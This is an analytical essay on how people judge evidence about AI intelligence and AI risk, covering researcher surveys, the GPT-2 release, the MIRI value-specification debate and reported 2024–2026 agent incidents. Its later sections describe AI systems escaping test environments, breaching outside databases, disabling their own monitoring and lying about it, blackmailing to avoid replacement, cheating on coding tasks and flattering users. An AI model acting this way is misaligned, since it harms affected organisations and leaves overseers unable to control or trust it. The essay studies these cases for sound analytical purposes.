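Few experiments have tested how people judge AI's thinking. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the logic of two unlabeled texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a person. About nine in ten guessed correctly which was which. Those who preferred the AI text praised its clear reasoning and its evidence, although the studies it cited were invented. Those who preferred the human text complained that the AI text lacked reasoning, and were more likely to say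 that AI is weak at logic.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's preconceptions affected their ratings. But in the first part of the study, participants gave their opinion of AI writing after rating the texts. Someone who found the AI text badly argued might reasonably have concluded that AI argues badly. With only one pair of texts, it is also impossible to say which group judged the logic correctly.

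The best evidence on what experts think is a survey of 303 researchers, mostly academics, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked them which criteria matter for intelligence and which of these the language models of the time lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
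|---|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving problems in a familiar field | 74% | 32% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, though about 40% thought future systems based on similar technology would be. Senior researchers were the most skeptical group, and 77% of them disagreed that current systems were intelligent, while 56% of students agreed. Researchers at different career stages chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so they disagreed mostly about whether current systems met them.

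More of the respondents considered ants intelligent than considered language models intelligent. This fits poorly with Tesler's theory that the AI effect comes from pride in being human, since someone protecting human uniqueness should be just as reluctant to call an ant intelligent. It fits somewhat better with Turing's theory that the effect comes from contempt for mechanism. A less psychological explanation is that researchers who care most about adaptability may be impressed that ants find food and build nests in a changing world.

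A single survey can't show whether anyone moved a standard, but one rough comparison over time is possible. In 2022, another survey found researchers evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. In the later survey, only about a third listed understanding as something language models lacked. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but their results differ in the opposite direction from what the AI effect would predict.

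Researchers could also repeat Højer and colleagues' survey as a better test of whether experts change their standards. Respondents had little faith in any existing test of intelligence, but the most popular option, with 37%, was tests of generalization such as Chollet's ARC puzzles, on which models have improved greatly since the survey. If far fewer of the same respondents now called generalization relevant to intelligence, that would be good evidence of the AI effect among experts. If they still called it relevant but fewer said that models lacked it, they would be learning from the results.

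### An experiment that would test the AI effect directly

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as a change in how people see a task after a machine succeeds at it. None of the experiments above recorded the same person's view of the same task both before and after the machine succeeded. Nearly all of them studied the general public, but if Turing was right about contempt for mechanism, experts may judge a machine more harshly because they know more about how it works.

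To check directly whether people change their standards, researchers could recruit people who work on AI, including both capability skeptics and colleagues who don't share their doubts. Each participant would first estimate how likely an intelligent machine would be to pass a certain test, and how likely an unintelligent one would be. The researchers would then tell a random half of the participants that an older model had failed the test, and the other half that a newer model had passed it. Both statements could be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to lie, but the test would need to be obscure enough that the participants didn't already know the scores.

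Everyone would then give their estimates again. The AI effect predicts that those who heard about the pass would now think it much easier for an unintelligent machine to pass, while those who heard about the failure would not. To tell evasion from honest learning, the researchers should also ask how much an earlier machine's failure on the same test had shown. An honest learner would now say it showed less than they had thought.

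Two more groups could help distinguish Tesler's explanation from Turing's. The first would consider a crow that had solved an equivalent puzzle, and should discount the crow's success if Tesler is right. The second would learn how the machine had solved its puzzle without leaked answers or shortcuts, and should discount the machine's success if Turing is right. The researchers should also ask everyone how dangerous such a machine could be, because none of these studies tested whether people who deny that a machine is intelligent also feel safer from it.

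## How those who warn of AI danger explain quiet outcomes

When a harm they described doesn't occur, people who warn of AI danger usually say that precautions prevented it, that it hasn't happened yet, or that the good behavior of today's systems is weak evidence of how more powerful ones will behave. Any of these explanations can be true, but each needs different evidence.

| Explanation | What the warner has to show | What would count against it |
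|---|---|---|
| Precautions prevented the harm | The precautions blocked something that would otherwise have happened | People drop the precautions and the harm still doesn't come |
| The harm hasn't come yet | The original warning allowed for this much time | The time runs out |
| Today's systems reveal little | There is a reason, apart from the quiet itself, why only more powerful systems would be dangerous | Systems that are powerful enough behave well |

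The explanations can also conflict. If a system was too weak to do the harm, restricting access to it didn't prevent that harm. A warner who credits the precautions and later says the system was too weak is probably looking for excuses.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Journalists simplified this into headlines about an AI that was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, and reported that it had seen no strong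 evidence of misuse.

Those who warned about GPT-2 could argue that things stayed quiet because OpenAI held the full model back. Hardly anyone outside the company could have misused it that spring, so those months are weak evidence of how dangerous it was. Later events are better evidence. In August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and from November anyone could download the original. If withholding the model had been all that prevented a flood of fake articles, the flood should have started then, but none that anyone traced to GPT-2 followed.

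Someone defending the prevention claim could reply that the nine months gave people time to prepare. During that time, outside researchers studied how extremists might adapt the model, and OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text. But a working detector doesn't show that anybody tried to flood the internet with GPT-2's writing and failed.

More likely, GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. Much stronger models later made fake text common and easy to produce, so OpenAI seems to have been right about the kind of harm and wrong about which model would cause it. Those who warn of AI danger can fairly say this, but they then have to give up the claim that the delay prevented the harm. The delay may still have been sensible, just as fire insurance can be sensible for a house that never burns down.

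### How much a quiet outcome should reassure a warner

The arithmetic that exposed the skeptic who switched from a hard test to an easy one also works for warners. Suppose a warner gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that some danger is real. If it isn't real, a quiet outcome is certain. If it is real, let q be the probability of a quiet outcome anyway, whether through precautions or luck. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the danger is real should be

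0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5) = q / (q + 1)

| What people did about the danger | q | Probability that the danger is real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and luck had a 10% chance of sparing them | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| They took precautions that had a 30% chance of working | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| They took precautions that had a 95% chance of working | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| They took precautions that were certain to work | 1 | 0.5 |

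In the 30% case, if there are 1,000 such warnings, the danger is real in 500 of them, and precautions keep 150 of those quiet. The other 500 are quiet because there was never any danger. Real dangers therefore make up 150 of the 650 quiet cases, or 23%.

A warner who beforehand gave the precautions a 30% chance of working should lower their probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.23 after a quiet outcome. If the same warner decides afterwards that the chance was 95%, the probability hardly changes. This is the same move the switcher makes, with precautions in place of an easy test.

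Claiming that precautions prevented harm can at most cancel the evidence that a quiet outcome gives against the danger. Even if the precautions were certain to work, the warner's probability of danger would only return to 0.5. It could not rise higher, because a quiet outcome is at least as likely when there is no danger.

The original warning often shows how likely the warner thought the precautions were to work. If harm is 50% likely without precautions, precautions with a 30% chance of working reduce that to 35% (0.5 × 0.7), while precautions with a 95% chance reduce it to 2.5%. Someone who campaigned on a one-in-three chance of disaster can't say later that the existing precautions were almost sure to work. They can say that the warning led people to adopt better precautions, which is often the purpose of a warning, and anyone can check whether this happened.

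A warner needs evidence other than the quiet outcome to justify becoming more worried than before. Suppose investigators look for an attempt that the precautions blocked. If the danger was real, they have an 80% chance of finding one, and if it wasn't, they have a 5% chance of mistaking something harmless for one. A warner who thought there was a 23% chance that the danger was real should raise that to 83% if the investigators report a blocked attempt and lower it to 6% if they don't. For GPT-2, the evidence might have been messages between spammers who wanted the full model and couldn't make do with the small one.

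The formula also covers harms that haven't come yet. Suppose a warner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the danger is real, and says that a real danger will strike within the next 20 years, with each year equally likely. Suppose also that nobody takes precautions. After five quiet years, q is 0.75 and the warner's probability should fall to 0.43. After ten, it should be 0.33. A warner who restarts the 20-year period every January and ignores the quiet years already past will stay at 0.5.

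If the danger lies only in systems more powerful than any that exist, q is close to 1, and a quiet year should barely change the warner's estimate. This position can be honest, but the original 0.5 then has to rest entirely on other arguments. The warner also has to say how powerful a system must be before its good behavior would count as evidence, because otherwise they can dismiss every well-behaved system as too weak.

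### Whether MIRI changed its claims about human values

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Its researchers often explained the problem with stories about wishes. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be farther from its center. The wish can come true even if she dies, because it leaves out most of what the person cares about.

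OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, mostly did what its users meant. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to think that a machine would struggle to understand human values, and MIRI's researchers answered that they had only ever doubted that it would care about them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that both sides had left something out. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, distinguished three things that an AI's developers might achieve:

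- The AI understands human values, though it might lie about them or stay silent.
- The developers can specify human values, meaning that they have something they can consult that judges outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person.
- The AI cares about human values and acts on them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values, and had always expected trouble getting it to care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also called human values hard to specify, and that GPT-4 had come close to specifying them, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably consider alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) somewhat easier than they had thought.

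He supported this with quotations from Nate Soares, now MIRI's president. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," Soares said. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

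Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the stories about wishes were meant to show how complicated a thing developers would have to get into an AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions was the easy part. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which wouldn't bring anyone much closer to building one. He admitted that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4 and so hadn't worded its old explanations to prevent this misreading.

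Barnett replied, correctly, that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. In his post, he had explicitly denied that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. Yudkowsky also added a foreword to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". One reviewer of Barnett's post found that implausible and still read the essay as a parable about AI.

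Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, addressed the charge itself. After Barnett explained the difference between understanding and specifying, Bensinger called the clarification helpful but said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a judge of outcomes that could be consulted an important part of the problem. Another commenter on MIRI's side pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe.

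Barnett countered with a passage from MIRI's side that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It describes a function that takes in a complete physical description of the universe and outputs "our true intended notion of value", and adds that this "probably solves the whole problem". The passage is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's answer, but such a function would do far more than GPT-4 does. Soares said that a judge good enough for everyday dilemmas could still fail when a powerful system searches every possible future for the one the judge rates highest, because the judge may have badly misjudged that future. Barnett had anticipated this objection and thought it set a stricter standard than the old essays did. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish has to capture "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like ordinary human judgment.

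MIRI distinguished between a machine understanding its designers' intentions and caring about them before GPT-4 appeared. Soares wrote in the abstract of his old paper on the subject that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also recalled telling people at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. This is only his memory of a conversation, but if it is accurate, he predicted the result that was supposed to have surprised him.

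MIRI's record on specification is worse. Its researchers once described specification as a serious difficulty and later as a minor one. They may have thought all along that it was the smaller of two problems, but a reader of the 2017 talk would not have guessed that they considered it so minor.

Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded another writer's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suggested that the old stories about literal-minded machines came from expecting language ability to arrive late. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became dangerous, he reasoned, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make it safe. A commenter defended the 2010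 remark, saying it was about how soon AI would go from understanding language to controlling Earth's destiny, and could still prove correct.

Yudkowsky also accepted that language models were a small reason for hope, but he thought the rise of neural networks was a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody understands how they work inside. Both sides therefore agreed that GPT-4's good sense should make people more hopeful, but disagreed about how much.

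That disagreement depends on whether training can make an AI care about people. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with mistaken ideas about physics will also make mistakes about chemistry, so training it to be more accurate corrects both. But an AI that cares nothing for people can be just as good at physics. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers control the training and can make it penalize whatever they like. If half the exercises reward decent conduct, training penalizes bad conduct just as it penalizes bad physics.

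Bensinger's answer was that training rewards what a system does, not why it does it. In his example, a developer wants an AI to make as many diamonds as possible, but the AI's goal is to calculate digits of pi. The AI realizes that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits later. It earns the same rewards as an AI that wants diamonds, so the rewards don't distinguish the two. If he is right, good behavior in training is weak evidence of good values. But his example shows only that such an AI is possible, and MIRI's pessimism depends on training being likely to produce one.

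Vojta Kovařík, an AI researcher who agreed with MIRI, was one of two people in the discussion who said, or came close to saying, what could change their minds. He granted that language models already care about people's preferences, but he doubted that powerful systems would do so robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down as they became more capable. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody could jailbreak, meaning trick into ignoring their rules, without separate filters on their inputs and outputs. This is a good commitment because researchers can check it on systems that are far too weak to take over.

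When Barnett asked Soares for something that people could do and models would not manage by, say, 2028, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to propose the indirect approaches that he and others favor, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He warned that the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. Passing it would show some original thinking about ethics but, by MIRI's own reasoning, would not show that the model cared about ethics.

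A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording and offered a simpler version. He wrote that around 2015, people who theorized about AI safety commonly believed developers would give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly, with disastrous results. Language models instead usually do what people mean. The simpler version is easier to accept, and it identifies a real failure to foresee how AI would develop. But it describes beliefs common in a community, so it can't show that Yudkowsky, Bensinger or Soares moved a goalpost.

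### The charge that the theory makes no testable predictions

Barnett made a broader accusation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in November 2025. The three run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and their essay begins by noting that critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their commercial interest in that warning being false is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

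In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody chose, and that once powerful enough, these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They accepted that nobody could be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they argued that a theory of how training works should also predict something about current systems, and that a theory that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable".

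Barnett and colleagues pointed out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered with the analogy of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but they argued that nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

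The example shows that fitting the facts isn't enough to support a sinister theory. But the coworker differs from a chatbot. People know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. The coworker could poison the office today, so each harmless batch is evidence of good intent. And nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming friendly. A job applicant who has rehearsed for the interview is a closer comparison. The applicant's charm doesn't suggest dishonesty, but it is weaker evidence of good character than the same charm in an old friend.

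Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reason to expect quiet outcomes for now. Their book describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. S.K. used the same reasoning in a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate takes place. S.K. argued that no known model could yet take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. On this view, everyone should have expected to see no plots in 2025, whether or not the theory was true.

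This answers the complaint about the missing plots, since q was close to 1. It doesn't support the theory, though, and it leaves Yudkowsky and Soares with a consistency problem. They discount current models' friendly behavior because a powerful AI might behave differently, but they cite current models' blackmail and flattery as signs of the strange drives they predict. Their critics dispute that reading. Rare misbehavior can be stronger evidence than routine good behavior, but only if it is more likely under the theory than under rival theories.

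Barnett and colleagues also questioned the gap itself, arguing that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some ways but not others. Microsoft is already in that position, they said, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily conquer the world. Developers could watch for problems during that stage and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when the models became far easier to control.

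A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay at the Effective Altruism Forum replied that early humans were smarter than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until one further jump in intelligence changed that. A long middle stage therefore doesn't guarantee that people will see the dangerous step coming. S.K. gave a different reason, taken from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has developed the wrong goals. The story illustrates how fixing problems as they appear might fail, but it isn't evidence that it will.

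The two sides could test part of this disagreement without a superintelligence. People should become more confident that good behavior will carry over if fixes that work on one model keep working on a much more capable successor without new repairs, and less confident if each generation misbehaves in new ways that need new repairs. Neither result would settle what happens at the final step to superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares could say in advance how much each would change their view.

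Both sides also support their view of training with comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little of what a brain ends up knowing, while training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, in which a child whose whole culture condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

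A commenter on the essay replied that developers don't set each connection by hand. They write a fairly simple measure of success and a rule for changing the network, and the rule sets the connections. Instructions that short would fit easily into a genome, so developers may have no finer control than evolution did. This is a good reply to the argument about control, but the comparison with evolution still doesn't hold, because developers can test a model, dislike the result and retrain it within weeks, whereas evolution had no intentions.

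The theory would also gain support if it had predicted something before others did. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals their developers set. A different commenter pointed out that researchers had already seen this. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding toward a target and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. A prediction that the whole field would have made isn't evidence for MIRI's theory over anyone else's.

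### Untestable claims that may be true

Even if Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are right that nobody can test the theory yet, it could still be true. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what the stars are made of. If someone had claimed then that the sun contained iron, they would have been right, but nobody could have tested the claim until about 25 years later, when scientists found the iron by analyzing sunlight.

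Kovařík and two coauthors made a similar point about AI in a 2024 paper, *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* They asked what a mathematical model would need to include to test the arguments that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They listed several requirements, each of which makes a model much more complicated. They took no position on whether the danger is real, but concluded that current scientific methods might be unable to detect it even if it is.

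A claim that is hard to test may be true, but being hard to test is no reason to believe it. The claim that superintelligent AI would be harmless can't be tested yet either. In the discussion of the Mechanize essay, one commenter put the chance that a single being would come to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, and admitted that the figure was a guess. If the evidence is too weak to support near-certainty of doom, it is also too weak to support that much confidence in safety.

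The theory of Yudkowsky and Soares could be far from proven and still justify strong precautions. S.K. imagined a superintelligence with an 80% chance of creating a utopia and a 20% chance of committing genocide, and argued that nobody should build it until the risk of genocide was negligible. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* therefore weakens their claim to certainty more than their case for caution.

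Their certainty is hard to defend, because by their own account the behavior of current systems can't justify much of it. It has to rest on a chain of reasoning about systems nobody has observed. If the chain has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of being correct given the ones before it, the chance that all five are correct is only about 59%. Extinction could also happen in a way the argument doesn't describe, so the total risk may be higher, but anyone who claims a higher risk needs a separate argument for it.

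## Warning signs explained as ordinary faults

AI systems have done several things that people had named in advance as signs of danger, and someone has usually found an ordinary explanation soon afterwards. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander compared this to chess. He thought that warning signs, like feats of intelligence, stop impressing people once a real machine produces them and somebody explains how.

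Alexander wrote that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do unwanted things that nobody had programmed, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these things, and hardly anyone was frightened.

### Two cases from 2024

Alexander's first example was Sakana, a Japanese startup's "AI scientist" that ran experiments on computer programs and wrote papers about them. Its developers gave it a time limit, and it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel looked into the case and was not impressed. Nobody had tried to stop Sakana from changing its own code, and its coding tool worked by taking an error message and suggesting a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the tool removed the limit.

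The second example was o1, an OpenAI model nicknamed Strawberry. Before its release, testers asked it to break into a protected file, but a mistake in their setup left the file out of reach. The model got into a part of the computer it wasn't supposed to use and got what it needed there. OpenAI called this benign and said it was the kind of troubleshooting it expected, but also said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. Alexander gave a more mundane explanation, which was that the testers had told a hacking AI to hack, had forgotten to exclude their own computer, and had made that computer easy to break into.

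Alexander admitted that people might be right to find all this boring. He wrote that it would have been wrong to declare intelligence solved when ELIZA "treated" its first patient, or to fear that GPT-4 has turned evil because it makes up journal references. But he worried that people would never stop reasoning this way. He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes escape from their computers and manipulate their users, and considers this a matter for cybersecurity staff.

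Some of Alexander's signs are too loose to be useful. He counted invented references as lies because a model "knows" they are false, but inventing a reference is very different from deceiving people to get something. Nearly any imperfect chatbot would show a sign worded that broadly, whether or not AI is dangerous. He also wrote that "everyone" had considered self-editing code a sign that the end had come, but he named no one who said so and later dismissed it. The people who found the signs boring may never have agreed with the people who named them.

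The comparison with chess is only partly right. Chess was a proxy for intelligence, so learning how Deep Blue played could fairly lower people's opinion of how intelligent it was. A warning sign is also a proxy, and Koppel's explanation discredited one. If a program deletes a time limit because it tries to fix every error, that is little evidence about whether AI systems seek power. But a break-in at a company is itself a harm, and explaining how it happened doesn't undo it, just as explaining how Deep Blue played didn't change the result of the match.

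### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people considered this a "warning shot".

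In September, OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, described agents that had got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and American governments, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. One of them had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

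By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), Forlini reported that the company rated two of the latest four as critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them for months.

A few days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted having no satisfying explanation. OpenAI was less certain than it had been in 2024, when it was sure that o1's behavior was benign.

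People drew opposite conclusions from the summer's events. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) called for fear and aggressive regulation. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo (2026) asked whether people should be more scared, because an AI had done what the warners feared, or feel safer, because everyone was still alive. The answer depends on what they had expected. The July break-in counts against both the prediction that test environments would hold and the prediction that the first escape would wipe out humanity.

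### Blaming the builder

In September 2026 a critic in WIRED compared a failed AI to a collapsed bridge, which people blame on the builder. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made much the same argument about the Hugging Face incident, saying that basic engineering practices could have prevented it entirely. In her view, talk of autonomous machines is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look extremely powerful. Higgins and Kamal Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, also objected to saying that a model has "gone rogue".

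Some of the coverage deserved this criticism. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went viral by describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations", with secret messages and acts of self-sacrifice. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, said OpenAI had encouraged such stories by writing as if the models were the main actors.

These are good arguments about who is responsible, but they don't make the harm less likely. When a bridge collapses because it was badly built, inspectors may well close the builder's other bridges, even though no one intended harm. Gary Marcus reasoned this way about AI agents in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), where he compared them to cars with defective brakes. A month earlier, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he had dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out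 humanity by 2030. He told PBS that OpenAI's failings were "amateur hour". It is consistent to believe, as he does, that the agents are badly made and dangerous but won't kill everyone soon.

If the fault lay with one careless builder, other companies should have been able to avoid it, but Anthropic had similar trouble. Marcus took this as proof that nobody can trust the current generation of agents, and he called for a recall. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute also found agents running on models from both companies taking unauthorized actions online. Both companies may have been careless. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. If he is right, carelessness will persist until the incentives change, so blaming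 carelessness is no reason to expect fewer incidents.

The bridge is also an imperfect comparison. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge. Unlike a bridge, an agent whose first approach fails may try several others, so its builders have to anticipate actions that nobody asked for.

### "It was prompted" and "it was only imitating"

Sometimes a person's instructions explain most of what an AI did. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to get help from a worker it contacted online. Quanta Magazine (2026) pointed out that the company's account left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The magazine suggested that companies tell frightening stories about their products because the stories are excellent advertising.

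Researchers can check whether the prompts caused the deception by running the test again without them. If the deception disappears, the original result is weak evidence of what the model does by itself. But it still shows what the model will do for anyone who gives it similar instructions, including a fraudster.

Prompting explains less about the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to hack another company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that this was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. He would call the agent rogue if the word meant it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. With this distinction, people can agree about what happened without settling whether a machine can want anything.

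Higgins had already addressed part of this. He doubted that OpenAI had placed any restriction on the agents entering outside servers. If it hadn't, those incidents are weak evidence about whether agents respect the limits people set. The two monitoring cases, which OpenAI disclosed a few weeks after he wrote, are harder to explain this way because monitoring is itself a safeguard. But the agents in those cases had apparently misread their instructions, so the cases don't show that agents will knowingly defy a clear rule.

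Other skeptics say the models are imitating stories about AIs. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to OpenAI's search for plotting in its agents' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Studies have found that models sometimes write plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached the answer. Newport also cited research showing that a model's output changes when the prompt mentions that it is an AI, perhaps because it was trained on so many stories about AIs.

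Newport's first point is a good reason neither to treat a sinister trace as a confession nor to be reassured by an innocent one. Investigators don't need the traces to know that an agent entered a database, because the database's own records can show it.

Imitation could be good news if developers can change the behavior by changing the prompt or the training text. Until they do, an agent that imitates a scheming AI can do as much damage as one that schemes, if it has the same access.

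### Counting every malfunction as confirmation

Some people who warn about AI risk make the opposite mistake. In *Rogue AI is already here* (March 2026), David Krueger, founder of an organization called Evitable, listed three incidents from a three-week period and saw a pattern in them. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted the emails of an AI safety director at Meta while ignoring her commands to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

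The three incidents involved different systems and quite possibly had different causes. They share only an unwanted result, which is true of all malfunctions. The number of incidents also means little unless we know how many agents were running. If people gave agents ten million tasks a week and one in a million failed in a newsworthy way, there would be ten such stories every week, even if AI posed no threat of catastrophe.

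The disclosures later in 2026 have a similar problem. OpenAI had just introduced a new reporting process, and many of the cases were months old. A sudden rise in published cases may therefore reflect more openness and better searching as well as more misbehavior.

If people who warn about AI risk say they expected the incidents, the incidents should also raise their confidence less. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI threatens a catastrophe, and expects a year of incidents like those of 2026 with 90% probability if it does and 60% if it doesn't, because careless companies would have accidents anyway. The incidents should raise their estimate from 50% to 60%, while a year without any should have lowered it to 20%.

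| | AI threatens a catastrophe | It doesn't | Probability of the threat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 1,000 possible worlds | 500 | 500 | |
| Worlds with such incidents | 450 | 300 | 450/750 = 60% |
| Worlds without them | 50 | 200 | 50/250 = 20% |

The incidents are much stronger evidence on narrower questions. They show that agents can do serious things nobody authorized, and that a leading company can take months to notice. Neither point depends on whether AI could kill everyone, so Futrelle had good grounds for demanding regulation.

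### "Alien drives" or human ones

The clearest dispute over what AI misbehavior shows is between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics at Mechanize. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of misbehavior in an online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail after learning that its operators planned to replace it. Another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that such cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and nothing like what people should see if making AIs nice were easy.

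Barnett and colleagues replied that every item on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They concluded that the list is better evidence for a "human drives" theory.

Both theories fit the behaviors on the list because most of those behaviors are methods, and the theories disagree about goals. A system with a humanlike wish to survive might blackmail the person about to shut it down. A system with a goal no person has ever had might do the same if it had learned from human writing that blackmail works. Flattery may not require either kind of goal, since training will tend to make a chatbot agreeable if people reward it for answers they like.

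The list does count against the view that making AIs nice is easy. But humanlike faults in an AI would count against that view too, so the list doesn't favor alien drives over human ones.

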